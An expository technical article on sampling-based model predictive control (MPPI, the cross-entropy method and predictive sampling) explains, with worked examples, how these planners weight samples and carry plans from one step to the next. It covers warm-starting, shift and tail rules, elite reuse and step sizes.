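# Warm-starting and plan shifting in sampling-based receding-horizon control

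## How does a sampling-based planner choose an action?

Sampling-based planning controls a machine by trial and error inside a simulation. Many times a second, a computer draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates where each would lead, scores the outcomes and uses the scores to produce one plan. The machine carries out only the beginning of that plan before the computer starts again. The approach suits cars sliding on dirt, walking robots and robot hands because it doesn't need the derivatives that classical optimizers use, which contact and friction make unreliable or unavailable.

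Three planners of this kind recur below: model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the cross-entropy method (CEM) and predictive sampling. All three draw and score candidates in much the same way, but they use the scores differently.

### The receding-horizon loop

Each of these planners runs inside a loop called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control (MPC). Lee (2026) describes the cycle as plan, act, measure and replan in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes from Yonsei University. The controller first estimates the machine's current state, such as a car's position, heading and speed. It then looks for a good sequence of H actions, where H is the horizon, and applies the first one without committing to the rest. Then it measures the state again and solves a new problem whose horizon ends one step later.

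The planner plans H actions but executes only the first. It needs the later ones because a first action that looks good on its own can still lead somewhere bad. Lee gives the example of an unstable system whose controller plans one step ahead and penalizes effort but not the state that step reaches. Doing nothing always minimizes the penalty, so the controller does nothing at every step, and the system diverges no matter how often the controller replans. The planner doesn't execute the whole plan because the plan relies on a model. Wind, wheel slip or a moving obstacle will push the real machine off the predicted path, and a fresh measurement lets the next plan start from where the machine actually is.

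The plan is the list of H actions the planner currently holds. The planner scores a candidate list by performing a rollout. It starts its model at the measured state, feeds in the actions one by one and adds up a cost, for example for leaving the track or driving too slowly. A rollout needs no derivatives, only a model that can run forward. If that model is wrong, the planner can choose a poor action even when every score looks excellent.

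In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. In a typical configuration, the planner simulated 1,200 candidate plans 40 times a second. Each plan covered 2.5 seconds in 100 steps, with steering and throttle values at each step, so it was a list of 200 numbers. This required about 4.8 million calls to the vehicle model every second, which a graphics processor can handle because the rollouts do not depend on one another.

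### From scored candidates to a plan

Suppose the planner starts with nothing in memory. It draws K candidate action sequences, V₁ to V_K, from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, called the proposal. The proposal's exploration covariance Σ sets how widely the candidates spread around the center. The planner then uses rollouts to compute a cost Jₖ for each candidate Vₖ.

Predictive sampling has the simplest rule for what comes next. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, built it at DeepMind as a deliberately plain baseline for their control software. The planner scores the plan it already holds, U, together with K − 1 noisy copies of it, and keeps whichever is cheapest:

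new U = the member of {U, V₁, …, Vₖ₋₁} with the lowest J, where k = K

On a fresh start, U is just the center of the Gaussian. Because U is scored alongside its perturbed copies, the chosen plan never scores worse than U from the same state in the same model. In the software, Howell and colleagues perturb a few control points and interpolate between them, rather than perturbing every action separately. This shrinks the search space and smooths the motion. They found the baseline "surprisingly competitive" with planners that use derivatives.

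CEM uses several good candidates instead of one, and usually takes several rounds over it. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, set out the standard procedure. After scoring a batch, the planner ranks it and keeps the elites, perhaps the best 10 out of 100. It then fits a new Gaussian to the elites alone:

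new mean = average of the elites

new covariance = average of (V − new mean)(V − new mean)ᵀ over the elites

The next round draws from this new Gaussian, so the search narrows toward better sequences. After the last round, the planner returns either the best sequence among the final elites or, in some variants, the final mean. Refitting the covariance lets CEM focus its search, but if the elites happen to lie close together, the spread collapses and later rounds draw near-copies of one sequence. Lee notes that implementations often impose a minimum spread for this reason.

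MPPI has no cutoff. Every candidate contributes to the new plan, with a weight that falls exponentially as its cost rises:

wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/λ) / Z

new U = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … (over all K candidates)

Here Z is the sum of exp(−Jⱼ/λ) over the batch, which makes the weights add up to one, and λ is the temperature. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) analyzes this form, in which the user fixes the sampling distribution in advance and the planner draws from it at every step.

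### Four samples, three answers

A one-action plan is enough to show the difference. Suppose we draw the four samples in the table from a Gaussian proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The temperature is λ = 1, and CEM keeps two elites.

| Sample | Cost | MPPI weight | CEM | Predictive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.24 | elite | |
| −0.2 | 4 | 0.03 | | |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.64 | elite | best |
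| 0.1 | 3 | 0.09 | | |
| **New plan** | | **0.76** | **0.75** | **1.0** |

For MPPI, the four exponentials are 0.135, 0.018, 0.368 and 0.050, which sum to 0.571. Dividing each by that sum gives the weights, and the weighted average of the samples is about 0.76. CEM averages 1.0 and 0.5 to get 0.75. It also narrows its Gaussian from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.25, so a second round would search mostly between 0.5 and 1.0. Predictive sampling uses the sample 1.0 unchanged. It would also score the center of the Gaussian, 0, but the neighboring samples suggest that this action has a cost between 3 and 4, so it would still choose 1.0.

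MPPI and CEM agree closely here only because of the settings chosen. CEM would have returned 0.53 with three elites and 1.0 with one.

A more important difference is that the planner has not simulated 0.76 or 0.75. Predictive sampling outputs a sequence it has already tested, while an average is a new sequence with an unknown cost. The average is often better than most of the sequences that went into it. But if half the good candidates steer left around a tree and half steer right, their average drives into the tree. Lee recommends rolling out the averaged plan before executing it, and Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, treats this kind of averaging between separate solutions as one of the main design problems for this family of methods.

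### Temperature and effective sample size

The temperature λ has the same units as the cost and determines how strongly a difference in cost affects the weights. If one candidate's cost is Δ higher than another's, its weight is smaller by a factor of exp(Δ/λ). For a cost difference of one unit, this factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

In the four-sample example, lowering λ to 0.1 moves the MPPI plan from 0.76 to 1.00, which is the best sample to two decimal places. Raising λ to 10 moves it to 0.40, close to the plain average of 0.35. MPPI therefore spans a range from picking the winner to ignoring the costs. (The vocabulary in the literature is treacherous here. Williams and colleagues call λ the "inverse temperature" although it divides the cost, and Howell and colleagues describe predictive sampling as "MPPI with infinite temperature", where the convention used here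 would make the temperature zero.)

No single value of λ works well for every task. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports a sweep of λ from 0.25 to 512 on four simulated tasks, with planners that use a learned model. At the low end, the weights concentrated on one or a few candidates and the updates became erratic. At the high end, poor candidates diluted the good ones. The researchers chose 4 for one task, 64 for two others and 128 for the fourth. This variation is expected, since a suitable λ depends on the scale of the cost.

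A single number summarizes how concentrated the weights are. The effective sample size is

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The effective sample size equals K when all K weights are equal and approaches 1 when one candidate has nearly all the weight. For the four samples above, it is about 2.1 at λ = 1, almost exactly 1 at λ = 0.1 and nearly 4 at λ = 10.

The effective sample size can be very low in practice. On a test problem shaped like a narrow valley, *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation* (2026) gives a value of 1.1 for ordinary MPPI with 100 samples. A variant that first uses curvature information to decide where to sample reached 23.4 with the same settings. In *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), the effective sample size in a run with 500 samples averaged about 0.003 of the batch, or 1.5 samples,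 and the system still converged. A controller can therefore work with a low effective sample size, though only a few samples meaningfully affect its average. When one sample holds nearly all the weight, MPPI does almost the same thing as predictive sampling.

Why not raise λ and use more of the batch? Because that changes the answer as well as the noise in it. Lei and colleagues separate the two errors. Even with infinitely many samples, MPPI at a positive temperature returns an average and not the cheapest plan, and this error disappears only as λ goes to zero (given a unique best plan that the sampling distribution can reach). With finitely many samples there is a second error, the gap between the computed average and the infinite-sample one. Lei and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most

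4a · √(mH/(Kδ)) · exp(C²/(2λ²))

where a bounds the size of any action, m is the number of inputs per step and C bounds the cost of a plan. The bound is far too loose to tell an engineer how many samples to buy. Its shape is still informative. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound, while halving the temperature multiplies the exponent by four.

### Proposal and base distribution

So far, the same Gaussian has both supplied the candidates and influenced the planner's answer, because the average can only reflect where the samples fall. The theory of MPPI separates these two roles.

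The proposal is the distribution from which the planner samples action sequences. The base distribution describes action sequences before the planner considers any cost, and MPPI penalizes results that deviate from it. Williams and colleagues usually base it on the uncontrolled system, with zero commands plus noise, and compare it to a prior in Bayesian statistics. The base can also include learned behavior. *RGB* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the sampling prior, so the planner starts from movements that already make sense for the robot.

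The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence from Q to P is the average of log(q(V)/p(V)) over sequences V drawn from Q, where q and p are the probability densities of Q and P. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping Q and P generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

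For two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ, one centered on U and the other on B, the formula reduces to

KL = ½ (U − B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (U − B)

This is half the squared shift of the center, measured in standard deviations. In the simplest case, which Lee works out, moving one number by one standard deviation gives half a nat. Moving it by two gives two nats. Small shifts add up in a long plan. If the noise is independent across inputs and steps, moving each of the race car's 200 numbers by a tenth of a standard deviation gives one nat.

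In the four-sample example, with the original Gaussian as the base, re-centering on MPPI's 0.76 gives a divergence of 0.29 nats, and re-centering on predictive sampling's 1.0 gives 0.5 nats. CEM moves its center about as far as MPPI but also shrinks its spread, so the equal-covariance formula does not apply. The general formula for two Gaussians gives about 1.2 nats, mostly because of the smaller spread.

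With this measure in hand, the problem behind MPPI takes one line. Among all distributions Q over action sequences, find the one that minimizes

(average cost under Q) + λ · KL(Q‖P)

where P is the base. The temperature now has a second meaning, as the price per nat of leaving the base. The solution is a density proportional to p(V) · exp(−J(V)/λ), which is the base reweighted toward cheap sequences. MPPI then fits a Gaussian of fixed covariance to this target. The best-fitting center is the target's mean, and the weighted average of the samples is an estimate of that mean.

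Drawing more samples does not remove the base distribution's influence on the chosen action. Suppose an action v has cost (v − 1)², the base has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ = 1. The cost is lowest at v = 1, but the target distribution's mean is 2/3, so an MPPI planner with unlimited samples would return 2/3.

The proposal, in contrast, is in principle only a matter of convenience. If the planner draws from a Gaussian centered on U while the base is centered on B, it can correct for the mismatch by adding

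λ (U − B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Vₖ

to the cost of each candidate. Suppose the same four samples had come from a proposal centered on 0.5, with the base still at 0. The correction raises the cost of the sample at 1.0 by 0.5 and lowers the cost of the sample at −0.2 by 0.1, and the MPPI plan drops from 0.76 to 0.70. The proposal over-represents actions above zero, and the correction takes that into account. With enough samples, any proposal that covers the relevant region leads to the same answer. With a limited batch the choice of proposal matters a great deal, since no weight can rescue a sequence that the planner never drew.

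CEM and predictive sampling have no such penalty in their update rules, although one can still measure how far they move from a base distribution. In predictive sampling, the Gaussian only generates options, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost, however far it lies from the mean. Walker and colleagues also derive the CEM update as a KL fit, but the target is the current proposal restricted to its low-cost region. From the second round on, the calculation no longer uses CEM's starting distribution.

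### Why planners rarely start afresh

A planner that draws from the same Gaussian every time is simple, because its action depends only on the measured state and the random draws, but it is wasteful. Lee points out that if useful sequences occupy a fraction r of the proposal, a batch of K draws misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ᴷ. With 1,200 draws, that probability is 30 percent when r is one in a thousand and 89 percent when r is one in ten thousand. Honda adds that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a fresh Gaussian over 200 numbers can easily miss the useful sequences.

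Most implementations therefore reuse the previous solution, shifting the remaining plan forward by one step and centering the next proposal on it. In the version of MPPI that Honda presents, the prior is centered on the previous solution. The planner draws its samples from this prior and also uses it as the reference that the new plan should stay close to. The two roles that the theory separates therefore coincide again, and both move at every step. Because each search starts from the previous solution, a long run of small searches may still be a series of separate choices among candidates, or it may have become a single steering process.

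## What is carried over from one step to the next?

The planner in Williams and colleagues' race car plans 100 steps of 25 milliseconds each and replans every 25 milliseconds, so successive plans cover almost the same stretch of time. Each new plan drops the step the car has just driven and adds one at the end. The other 99 steps cover the same times in both plans, so the planner already has values for 198 of the 200 numbers it has to choose.

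In *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (2019), Wagener, Cheng and colleagues base the case for reuse on this overlap. Because the two problems share every action except the first and the last, the old solution shifted forward by one step should be almost as good for the new problem as it was for the old one. If the best route from A to C passes through B, the rest of that route is also the best way from B to C. Likewise, a perfectly solved plan in a perfect model would stay optimal for the remaining steps. Real planners fall short of this because they solve each problem only approximately, and the machine rarely ends up exactly where the model predicted. Lee adds that a moving obstacle or a change of task can invalidate the old plan altogether.

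Wagener and colleagues also give a way to measure how much the reuse is worth. They treat control as a repeated game in which the planner commits to the moved-forward plan, then learns the new state and pays for the gap between that plan's cost and the lowest possible cost. Drawing on a theorem by Eric Hall and Rebecca Willett, they show that for a broad family of planners the sum of these gaps scales with

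the sum over all steps of ‖new best plan − old best plan moved forward‖

The sum of gaps can be small even when the best plan changes a lot from step to step, as long as moving the previous plan forward predicts the change. A small sum doesn't guarantee good driving, because it means only that the plans are consistent with the planner's own objective, which may rest on a poor model or too short a horizon.

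### The shift

The shift is the operation that moves the plan forward. It drops the executed action, moves every later action up one place and fills the empty last place with a new action, the tail. Suppose the planner has just settled on the plan

(0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1)

and the machine executes 0.8. With a zero as the tail, the planner starts its next search from

(0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0)

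and if it repeats the last action instead, it starts from

(0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, −0.1)

The 0.5 now at the front may still change, because the planner samples around the whole list and updates it before the machine executes the first entry. An action enters the plan as a tail and goes through H updates before the machine executes it. In the race car, that means 100 updates over 2.5 seconds.

*Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Ito, Honda and Wasa, 2026) writes the shift with a zero tail as a matrix S that multiplies the plan. For one action per step, S has ones just above its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a five-step plan by S five times leaves only zeros, so a planner whose updates changed nothing would carry out its old plan and then command zero forever. Repeating the last action instead adds a 1 in the bottom right corner of S, and the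 same planner would eventually command −0.1, the plan's last action, forever. The tail rule therefore affects how far a weakly corrected plan can drift.

The controller shifts its plan at the end of each control period. The standard MPPI controller in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) shifts the weighted average without filtering it first. Williams and colleagues apply a smoothing filter to the average before execution, so their planner carries the smoothed plan forward. Neither controller reuses the rollouts or their costs, because they were computed from a state that the machine has already left.

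### Choosing the tail

The old plan has no entry for the last step of the new horizon, because its own horizon ended one step earlier. Wagener and colleagues let the designer choose how to fill it and mention two options, repeating the last entry or inserting a default value. Any such rule is a guess about what the machine should do at the end of the horizon.

A zero tail is a good guess if zero commands are safe, which depends on what the commands represent. For a car whose commands are steering and throttle, zero means rolling straight ahead. In *Deep Model Predictive Optimization*, Sacks, Rana and colleagues (2023) flew a small quadrotor whose commands include total thrust, so a zero tail would plan for the aircraft to fall at the end of every horizon. A designer can avoid this by measuring thrust relative to hovering or by choosing another default. Sacks and colleagues leave the default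 as a setting to tune, and *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control on Jump Diffusion Processes* (2018) likewise fills the last step with a fixed value chosen in advance.

Repeating the last action suits motions that change slowly compared with the length of a step. A car that is halfway round a long bend at the end of its horizon should probably keep turning. If the horizon ends during a brief swerve, repeating the last action extends the swerve, and later updates have to remove the extension.

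The cost function can penalize one rule more than another. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) adds a penalty on the squared difference between neighboring actions. In the example above, a zero tail creates a jump of 0.1 and a small penalty, but if the plan ended in 0.8, the penalty would be 64 times as large. Repeating the last action creates no jump. The paper's planner stores both the actions and the increments from which it builds them, so it has to shift both sequences and fill in their ends.

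*Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (Sacks and Boots, 2022) describes the usual shift as appending either a zero or a random action. A random action isn't based on any prediction about the future, but it is useful when the planner carries many sequences, because different random actions make them end differently. When the planner carries only one sequence, the random action becomes the center of the next search at that position, and the planner gains little from it.

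Lee suggests taking the tail from a local controller or from a reference. A local controller is a simple feedback rule that works near some desired motion, such as one that keeps a robot balanced once it is nearly upright. The planner rolls out its plan to predict the final state, then uses the controller to compute the next action from that state. This uses more information than any of the other rules, but the predicted final state must be roughly right and lie where the local controller works. A reference, such as a precomputed trajectory, supplies the tail without a feedback calculation but is useful only if the machine is still close to the trajectory.

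### The center and the spread

A Gaussian proposal has a mean and a covariance, and planners differ in which of the two they carry over. MPPI, as Ito and colleagues describe it, carries over only the mean. It resets the covariance at every step to the Σ that the designer chose, so the width of the search stays the same from step to step.

CEM shows why it is useful to reset the spread at each step. In the four-sample example, one round of CEM reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. If the next step started from 0.25 and shrank it by the same factor, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.06, and soon the planner could hardly respond to a new obstacle. The usual CEM controller therefore shifts the mean and starts again with a wide spread. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant et al., 2020) follows this rule and fills the end of the shifted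 mean by repeating its last action.

Carrying the spread is possible too. Sacks and colleagues use a version of MPPI that re-estimates the covariance from the weighted samples and shifts it together with the mean. To keep one batch from changing it too abruptly, the update mixes old and new values with a step size between 0 and 1. Wagener and colleagues apply the same idea to the mean:

new mean = (1 − step size) × shifted mean + step size × weighted average of the samples

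Ordinary MPPI has a step size of 1. If the shifted plan begins with 0.5 and the samples average 0.7 in that position, ordinary MPPI moves to 0.7, while a step size of 0.6 gives 0.62. With a step size below 1, the old plan influences the result in two ways, because it determines where the samples fall and is also averaged with their mean. Wagener and colleagues used step sizes of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in experiments with a real car.

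### Reusing the elites

The mean is a small part of what a search produces. Pinneri and colleagues calculate that CEM, with the settings of a widely used earlier planner, throws away about 55,000 simulated actions at every step. Their improved version, iCEM, uses two rules to keep some of the simulated action sequences.

"Keep elites" applies within a single step. After each CEM round, the planner adds a fraction of that round's elites to the next round's candidates, so a good sequence can be kept even if none of the new samples are close to it.

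Between steps, a planner using "shift elites" takes a fraction of the elites from the last round, drops the first action from each, appends a random one and adds the resulting sequences to the first batch of the next step. In the experiments of Pinneri and colleagues, where the horizon was 30, each of these sequences had 29 old actions and one new one. The planner scores them from the new state in the same way as the fresh samples, and they become elites again only if their cost is low enough.

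The fraction is 0.3 in all of these experiments, so a planner with 10 elites would carry over three. Pinneri and colleagues did not keep the whole set because it would shrink the variance drastically in the first round. The old elites come from several rounds of narrowing, so they lie close together and have low costs, while fresh samples come from a wide Gaussian and are mostly worse. If all ten old elites entered the pool, they would probably take most of the ten elite places again. The refitted Gaussian would then be narrow before the planner had evaluated other plans, which would largely undo the effect of resetting the spread.

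Shifted elites can preserve routes to both the left and right of a tree for at least one more comparison, whereas a mean would merge them. In iCEM, the machine executes the first action of the best sequence found, but the planner shifts the mean, which may have begun with a different action. The shifted mean may therefore continue a plan that the machine did not follow. If the best sequence is among the elites carried over, the planner also has its true continuation.

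### Partial and complete restarts

A planner can also keep only part of the old solution. Kobayashi and Fukumoto (2022), in *Real-time Sampling-based Model Predictive Control based on Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, introduce a warm ratio η between 0 and 1 for this purpose:

starting value = (1 − η) × default + η × shifted old value

The blending formula applies to both the mean and the standard deviation. The defaults are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last step in the plan takes these values. The two reasons given for blending are that the previous search may have stopped before finding a good answer and that the model may be wrong.

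The ratio η limits how long an old value influences the planner. Without new evidence, an old value loses half its influence at every step when η = 0.5, so about 6 percent remains after four steps. At η = 0.25, less than half a percent remains after the same four steps.

Kobayashi and Fukumoto chose different warm ratios, η, for different computing budgets. They used η = 0 for simple simulated tasks, where a graphics processor evaluated 4,096 candidates per round. With only 32 candidates, they used 0.25 for harder simulated tasks on an ordinary processor and 0.5 for a real mobile robot. Keeping earlier results is more useful when a planner can test few candidates, although Kobayashi and Fukumoto also warn that a warm start risks overfitting. Their fastest method also carries over the state of its optimizer. The optimizer takes larger steps in later rounds, and the warm ratio determines how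 much of this acceleration is kept for the next search. After ten rounds, a ratio of 0.25 lets the next search begin as if it were already a little past its third round.

PlaNet, a system that learns to control simulated robots from camera images, carries over no plan. It restarts CEM from zero mean and unit variance after every new observation "to avoid local optima" (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). Local optima are plans that no small change would improve, although a very different plan would be better. Restarting prevents the planner from getting stuck near its previous plan, but it must then find a good action sequence without a previous plan to start from. This is practical because PlaNet predicts rewards in a compact learned representation without generating images, so it can evaluate thousands of sequences per step.

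Although PlaNet discards its plan at each step, it carries over an estimate of the hidden state. It bases this estimate on all its past observations and actions, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. Restarting the plan isn't necessary with a learned model of this type. Pinneri and colleagues ran iCEM, with its shifted mean and elites, in a reimplementation of PlaNet.

The table applies four of these rules to the plan (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1). The default standard deviation is 1, and the CEM-type searches have narrowed it to 0.25 by the time the machine acts.

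| Rule | Center of the next search | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI, zero tail | (0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0) | 1 |
| CEM with shifted mean, last action repeated | (0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, −0.1) | 1 |
| Warm ratio of 0.5 | (0.25, 0.1, 0.0, −0.05, 0.0) | 0.625, and 1 for the tail |
| Restart, as in PlaNet | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

### When steps and updates do not match

So far, each update has moved the plan by exactly one step. That works when a model step is as long as a control period, as it is for the race car. But planners that look further ahead often use longer model steps to save computation.

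*MPPI-based Informative Trajectory Planning for Search and Capture of Drifting Targets* (Sudha, Popović and Coates, 2026) describes a planner for a small boat that searches for floating litter. The boat has to plan over long horizons but also needs frequent commands. If each model step lasts one second and the controller updates five times a second, shifting the plan at every update would advance it by five seconds for each second of real time. The planner therefore shifts the plan only once per model step, which is every fifth update in this example, and reuses it unshifted in between. It still improves the plan at every update. Just before a shift, the plan lags real time by almost one model step.

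The boat also switches to a simpler steering rule when it closes in on a piece of litter. The MPPI planner keeps running during the chase, even though the boat isn't following its commands. When the chase ends, the planner can therefore start from a recent plan instead of one made before the chase.

In other planners, the search and the control loop run asynchronously, each at its own rate, and the machine follows the newest plan available. Kobayashi and Fukumoto mention a four-legged robot that combined a fast low-level controller with a CEM planner in this way to reduce the effect of the planner's delay. With asynchronous planning, the time between two plans is rarely a whole number of steps, so the planner can't just shift the previous plan by one step.

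A spline, a smooth curve through a few control points, gets around this. The control points that Howell and colleagues perturb in predictive sampling define an action at every moment, so a planner can read the old curve at any set of new times. Suppose the five numbers in the example are control points 0.1 seconds apart with straight lines between them, and the next search starts 0.05 seconds later. Reading the curve half a step further along and holding its final value gives

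(0.65, 0.35, 0.10, −0.05, −0.1)

This half-step shift loses a little detail because each value read between two points is their average. After a second half-step, the plan is (0.5, 0.225, 0.025, −0.075, −0.1), while a single full step would have given (0.5, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1, −0.1). Over many fractional shifts, linear interpolation flattens sharp changes unless the new samples restore them.

### Learned shifts

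All the shifts above are fixed rules that treat every plan the same way, whatever numbers it contains. Sacks and Boots replaced the rule with a neural network because their planner could not shift plans this way. The planner searches the input space of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into action sequences suited to the surroundings. Each number in an input can affect many actions, so no single number corresponds to the action just executed, and the planner has nothing to drop or move forward.

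They train the shift network and the flow together by running the planner through whole episodes and propagating the errors back through its successive updates. They note that the planner's performance depends heavily on the quality of the shift, because it makes only one update per step and cannot correct a poor starting point with further updates in that step.

Sacks and colleagues returned to ordinary action sequences a year later and taught a network to correct the standard shift:

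new mean = shifted mean + learned correction

new covariance = shifted covariance × learned scaling, entry by entry

They argue that the standard shift works well when neighboring problems are similar, but that a strong gust of wind can make the old plan a bad place to start. Their correction can widen the search or move its center to suit the disturbances the aircraft usually meets. The network computes the shift from only the old plan's mean and covariance, not the newly measured state, so it can't adapt the shift to a particular gust. The planner uses the measured state afterwards, as the starting point for rolling out its new samples.

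To train the network by reinforcement learning, Sacks and colleagues had to define the state as both the aircraft's state and the previous plan parameters. The aircraft's state alone is not enough to predict what the controller will do, because two flights that reach the same position and speed with different plans in memory can continue differently. For this reason, they classify the complete controller as a recurrent policy, even though none of its networks is recurrent.

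## Why does repeated sampling around the last plan amount to local search?

Local search methods keep one current solution, called the incumbent, and look near it for a solution with a lower objective value. When they find one, it becomes the new incumbent. Because these methods don't search the whole space, they reach only solutions that a series of small improvements leads to. A sampling planner that shifts its plan does local search, because it centers each new batch of samples on the shifted plan from the previous control step.

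### Keeping the best candidate

Predictive sampling fits this definition. The plan is the incumbent, and its noisy copies are the neighbors. Howell and colleagues describe the update as random search, a method from the 1960s. If the state never changed, repeating the update would never raise the plan's cost.

The size of the noise determines how far from the last plan the planner searches. Along any one direction, about one Gaussian sample in 30,000 lands more than four standard deviations out on a given side, so a batch of 1,000 usually contains none that far in that direction. The planner can find a better plan beyond that distance only if some plan in between also has a lower cost than the current one.

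MPPI has no incumbent in the strict sense, because it moves to the weighted average of its samples even when that average has a higher cost than the old plan. An exact calculation of one update shows why it still searches locally.

### One MPPI update on a quadratic cost

Take a plan with a single action u and the cost M(u − u\*)², where u\* is the best action and M sets how steeply the cost rises around it. The proposal is a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ². With unlimited samples, the MPPI average is the mean of a distribution whose density is proportional to

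exp(−(u − m)²/(2σ²)) · exp(−M(u − u\*)²/λ)

The first factor comes from the proposal and the second from the weights. Both are Gaussian curves, so their product is one too. The precision of a Gaussian is the inverse of its variance, which is 1/σ² for the first curve and 2M/λ for the second. The mean of the product is the average of the two centers, weighted by precision:

new mean = (m/σ² + 2Mu\*/λ) / (1/σ² + 2M/λ)

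Multiplying top and bottom by σ² and writing s = 2σ²M/λ gives

new mean = (m + su\*)/(1 + s) = m + κ(u\* − m), with κ = s/(1 + s)

One update therefore moves the plan a fraction κ, called the update weight, of the way from the old plan to the best one. The update weight depends on the exploration variance σ² and the temperature λ only through their ratio, so doubling σ² has the same effect as halving λ.

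| s | κ | Updates needed to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 |

In the earlier example, the cost was (v − 1)² and the standard deviation and λ were both 1. This gives s = 2, which is why MPPI returned 2/3 and not 1. If each search starts from the previous result, the second update gives 8/9 and the third gives 26/27. The plan approaches the true minimum because the base distribution moves with the proposal. A planner that corrected its weights to keep the base at zero would return 2/3 every time. Honda compares the moving prior to the initial guess in an iterative optimizer.

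Ito and colleagues derive the same update for whole plans, assuming a linear model and a quadratic cost. Each direction in the space of plans has its own κ. If σ = 1, λ = 1, and the cost has M = 10 in one direction and M = 0.1 in another, the update weights are 0.95 and 0.17. After five updates, the gap in the steep direction has practically vanished, while 40 percent of the gap in the shallow direction remains.

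In a running controller, the optimum also moves between updates because the machine is in a new state and the horizon ends later. The shift predicts part of this movement. Suppose the unpredicted part is always d, in the same direction. Each update removes a fraction κ of the gap between the plan and the optimum, and the movement then adds d, so the gap settles at d/κ just before each update and d/s just after it. With s = 2, the updated plan trails the optimum by d/2. With s = 0.1, it trails by 10d, and Ito and colleagues show that a correction this weak can let the whole system diverge on an unstable machine.

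### A penalty for leaving the shifted plan

Wagener and colleagues extended this picture of partial steps beyond quadratic costs. They wrote a whole family of planners as one algorithm, dynamic mirror descent, which alternates two operations:

new θ = the θ that minimizes γ(g·θ) + D(θ, θ̃)

next θ̃ = the new θ, shifted forward

Here θ denotes the proposal's parameters, such as its mean, and θ̃ denotes their values after the last shift. The vector g is the gradient of the planner's loss at θ̃, and γ is the step size. Optimizing the first term alone would send θ infinitely far downhill. The second term, a Bregman divergence, is a penalty that grows as θ moves away from the shifted plan, which limits the length of the step.

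The penalty determines the kind of step. Half the squared distance gives ordinary gradient descent, θ = θ̃ − γg. For a Gaussian proposal, the KL divergence gives the blend of shifted mean and sample average that Wagener and colleagues use for their MPPI variants. Standard MPPI and one-round CEM are both cases with γ = 1, but they use different losses. CEM uses the negative logarithm of the probability that a draw costs less than the elite threshold, while MPPI uses the negative logarithm of the average of exp(−J/λ). At high temperatures, the MPPI loss is close to the average cost minus a multiple of the cost's variance, so MPPI somewhat favors a proposal with a few excellent outcomes over one that is reliably decent.

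Wagener and colleagues judge the shifted plans by a sum of gaps called dynamic regret, which they bound using a theorem about convex problems. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, so a planner that always steps downhill can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Steering around a tree is not a convex problem. The mirror-descent form still describes what the planner does there, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner follows the best plan.

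### What the step size does

On a quadratic cost, an MPPI update with step size γ closes a fraction γκ of the gap between the current plan and the minimum, where κ is the fraction closed when γ = 1. With κ = 2/3 and γ = 0.6, the update closes 40 percent of the gap. A smaller γ can help when there are few samples, because each batch then gives a noisy estimate of the best change to the plan, and smaller updates average that noise over several control steps.

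Wagener and colleagues first tested this on a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole, using a model with the wrong pole length. When they minimized the plain average cost, a step size of 0.01 worked well and the number of samples mattered little. With the MPPI and CEM losses, more samples allowed larger steps, and step sizes above 1 gave clear gains over a wide range of settings with continuous controls. For MPPI, the quadratic formula may explain these gains, since a full step always stops short of the optimum and a step size of 1/κ would reach it.

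In a simulator of the dirt-track car, 192 samples with a well-chosen step size came within a couple of seconds per lap of 3,840 samples with a step size of 1. Beyond 1,920 samples the gains were small. The experiments on the real car gave these average lap times in seconds:

| Target speed | Samples | Step size 1 | Step size 0.8 | Step size 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s | 1,920 | 31.76 | 31.81 | 32.83 |
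| 9 m/s | 64 | 33.74 | 33.84 | 33.61 |
| 11 m/s | 64 | 31.05 | not tested | 30.30 |

The car had weaker batteries in the 64-sample runs, so only times within a row are comparable. With many samples, small steps added about a second per lap. With 64 samples at the lower speed, they made no difference, possibly because the controller in the steering servo already smoothed the commands. At the higher speed, the lap times differed by little more than their spread, but the car drove smoothly with a step size of 0.6, whereas with a step size of 1 it wobbled, turned around at one point and crashed in one trial. The evidence for small steps is strongest with few samples and a demanding task.

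### Gradient descent without derivatives

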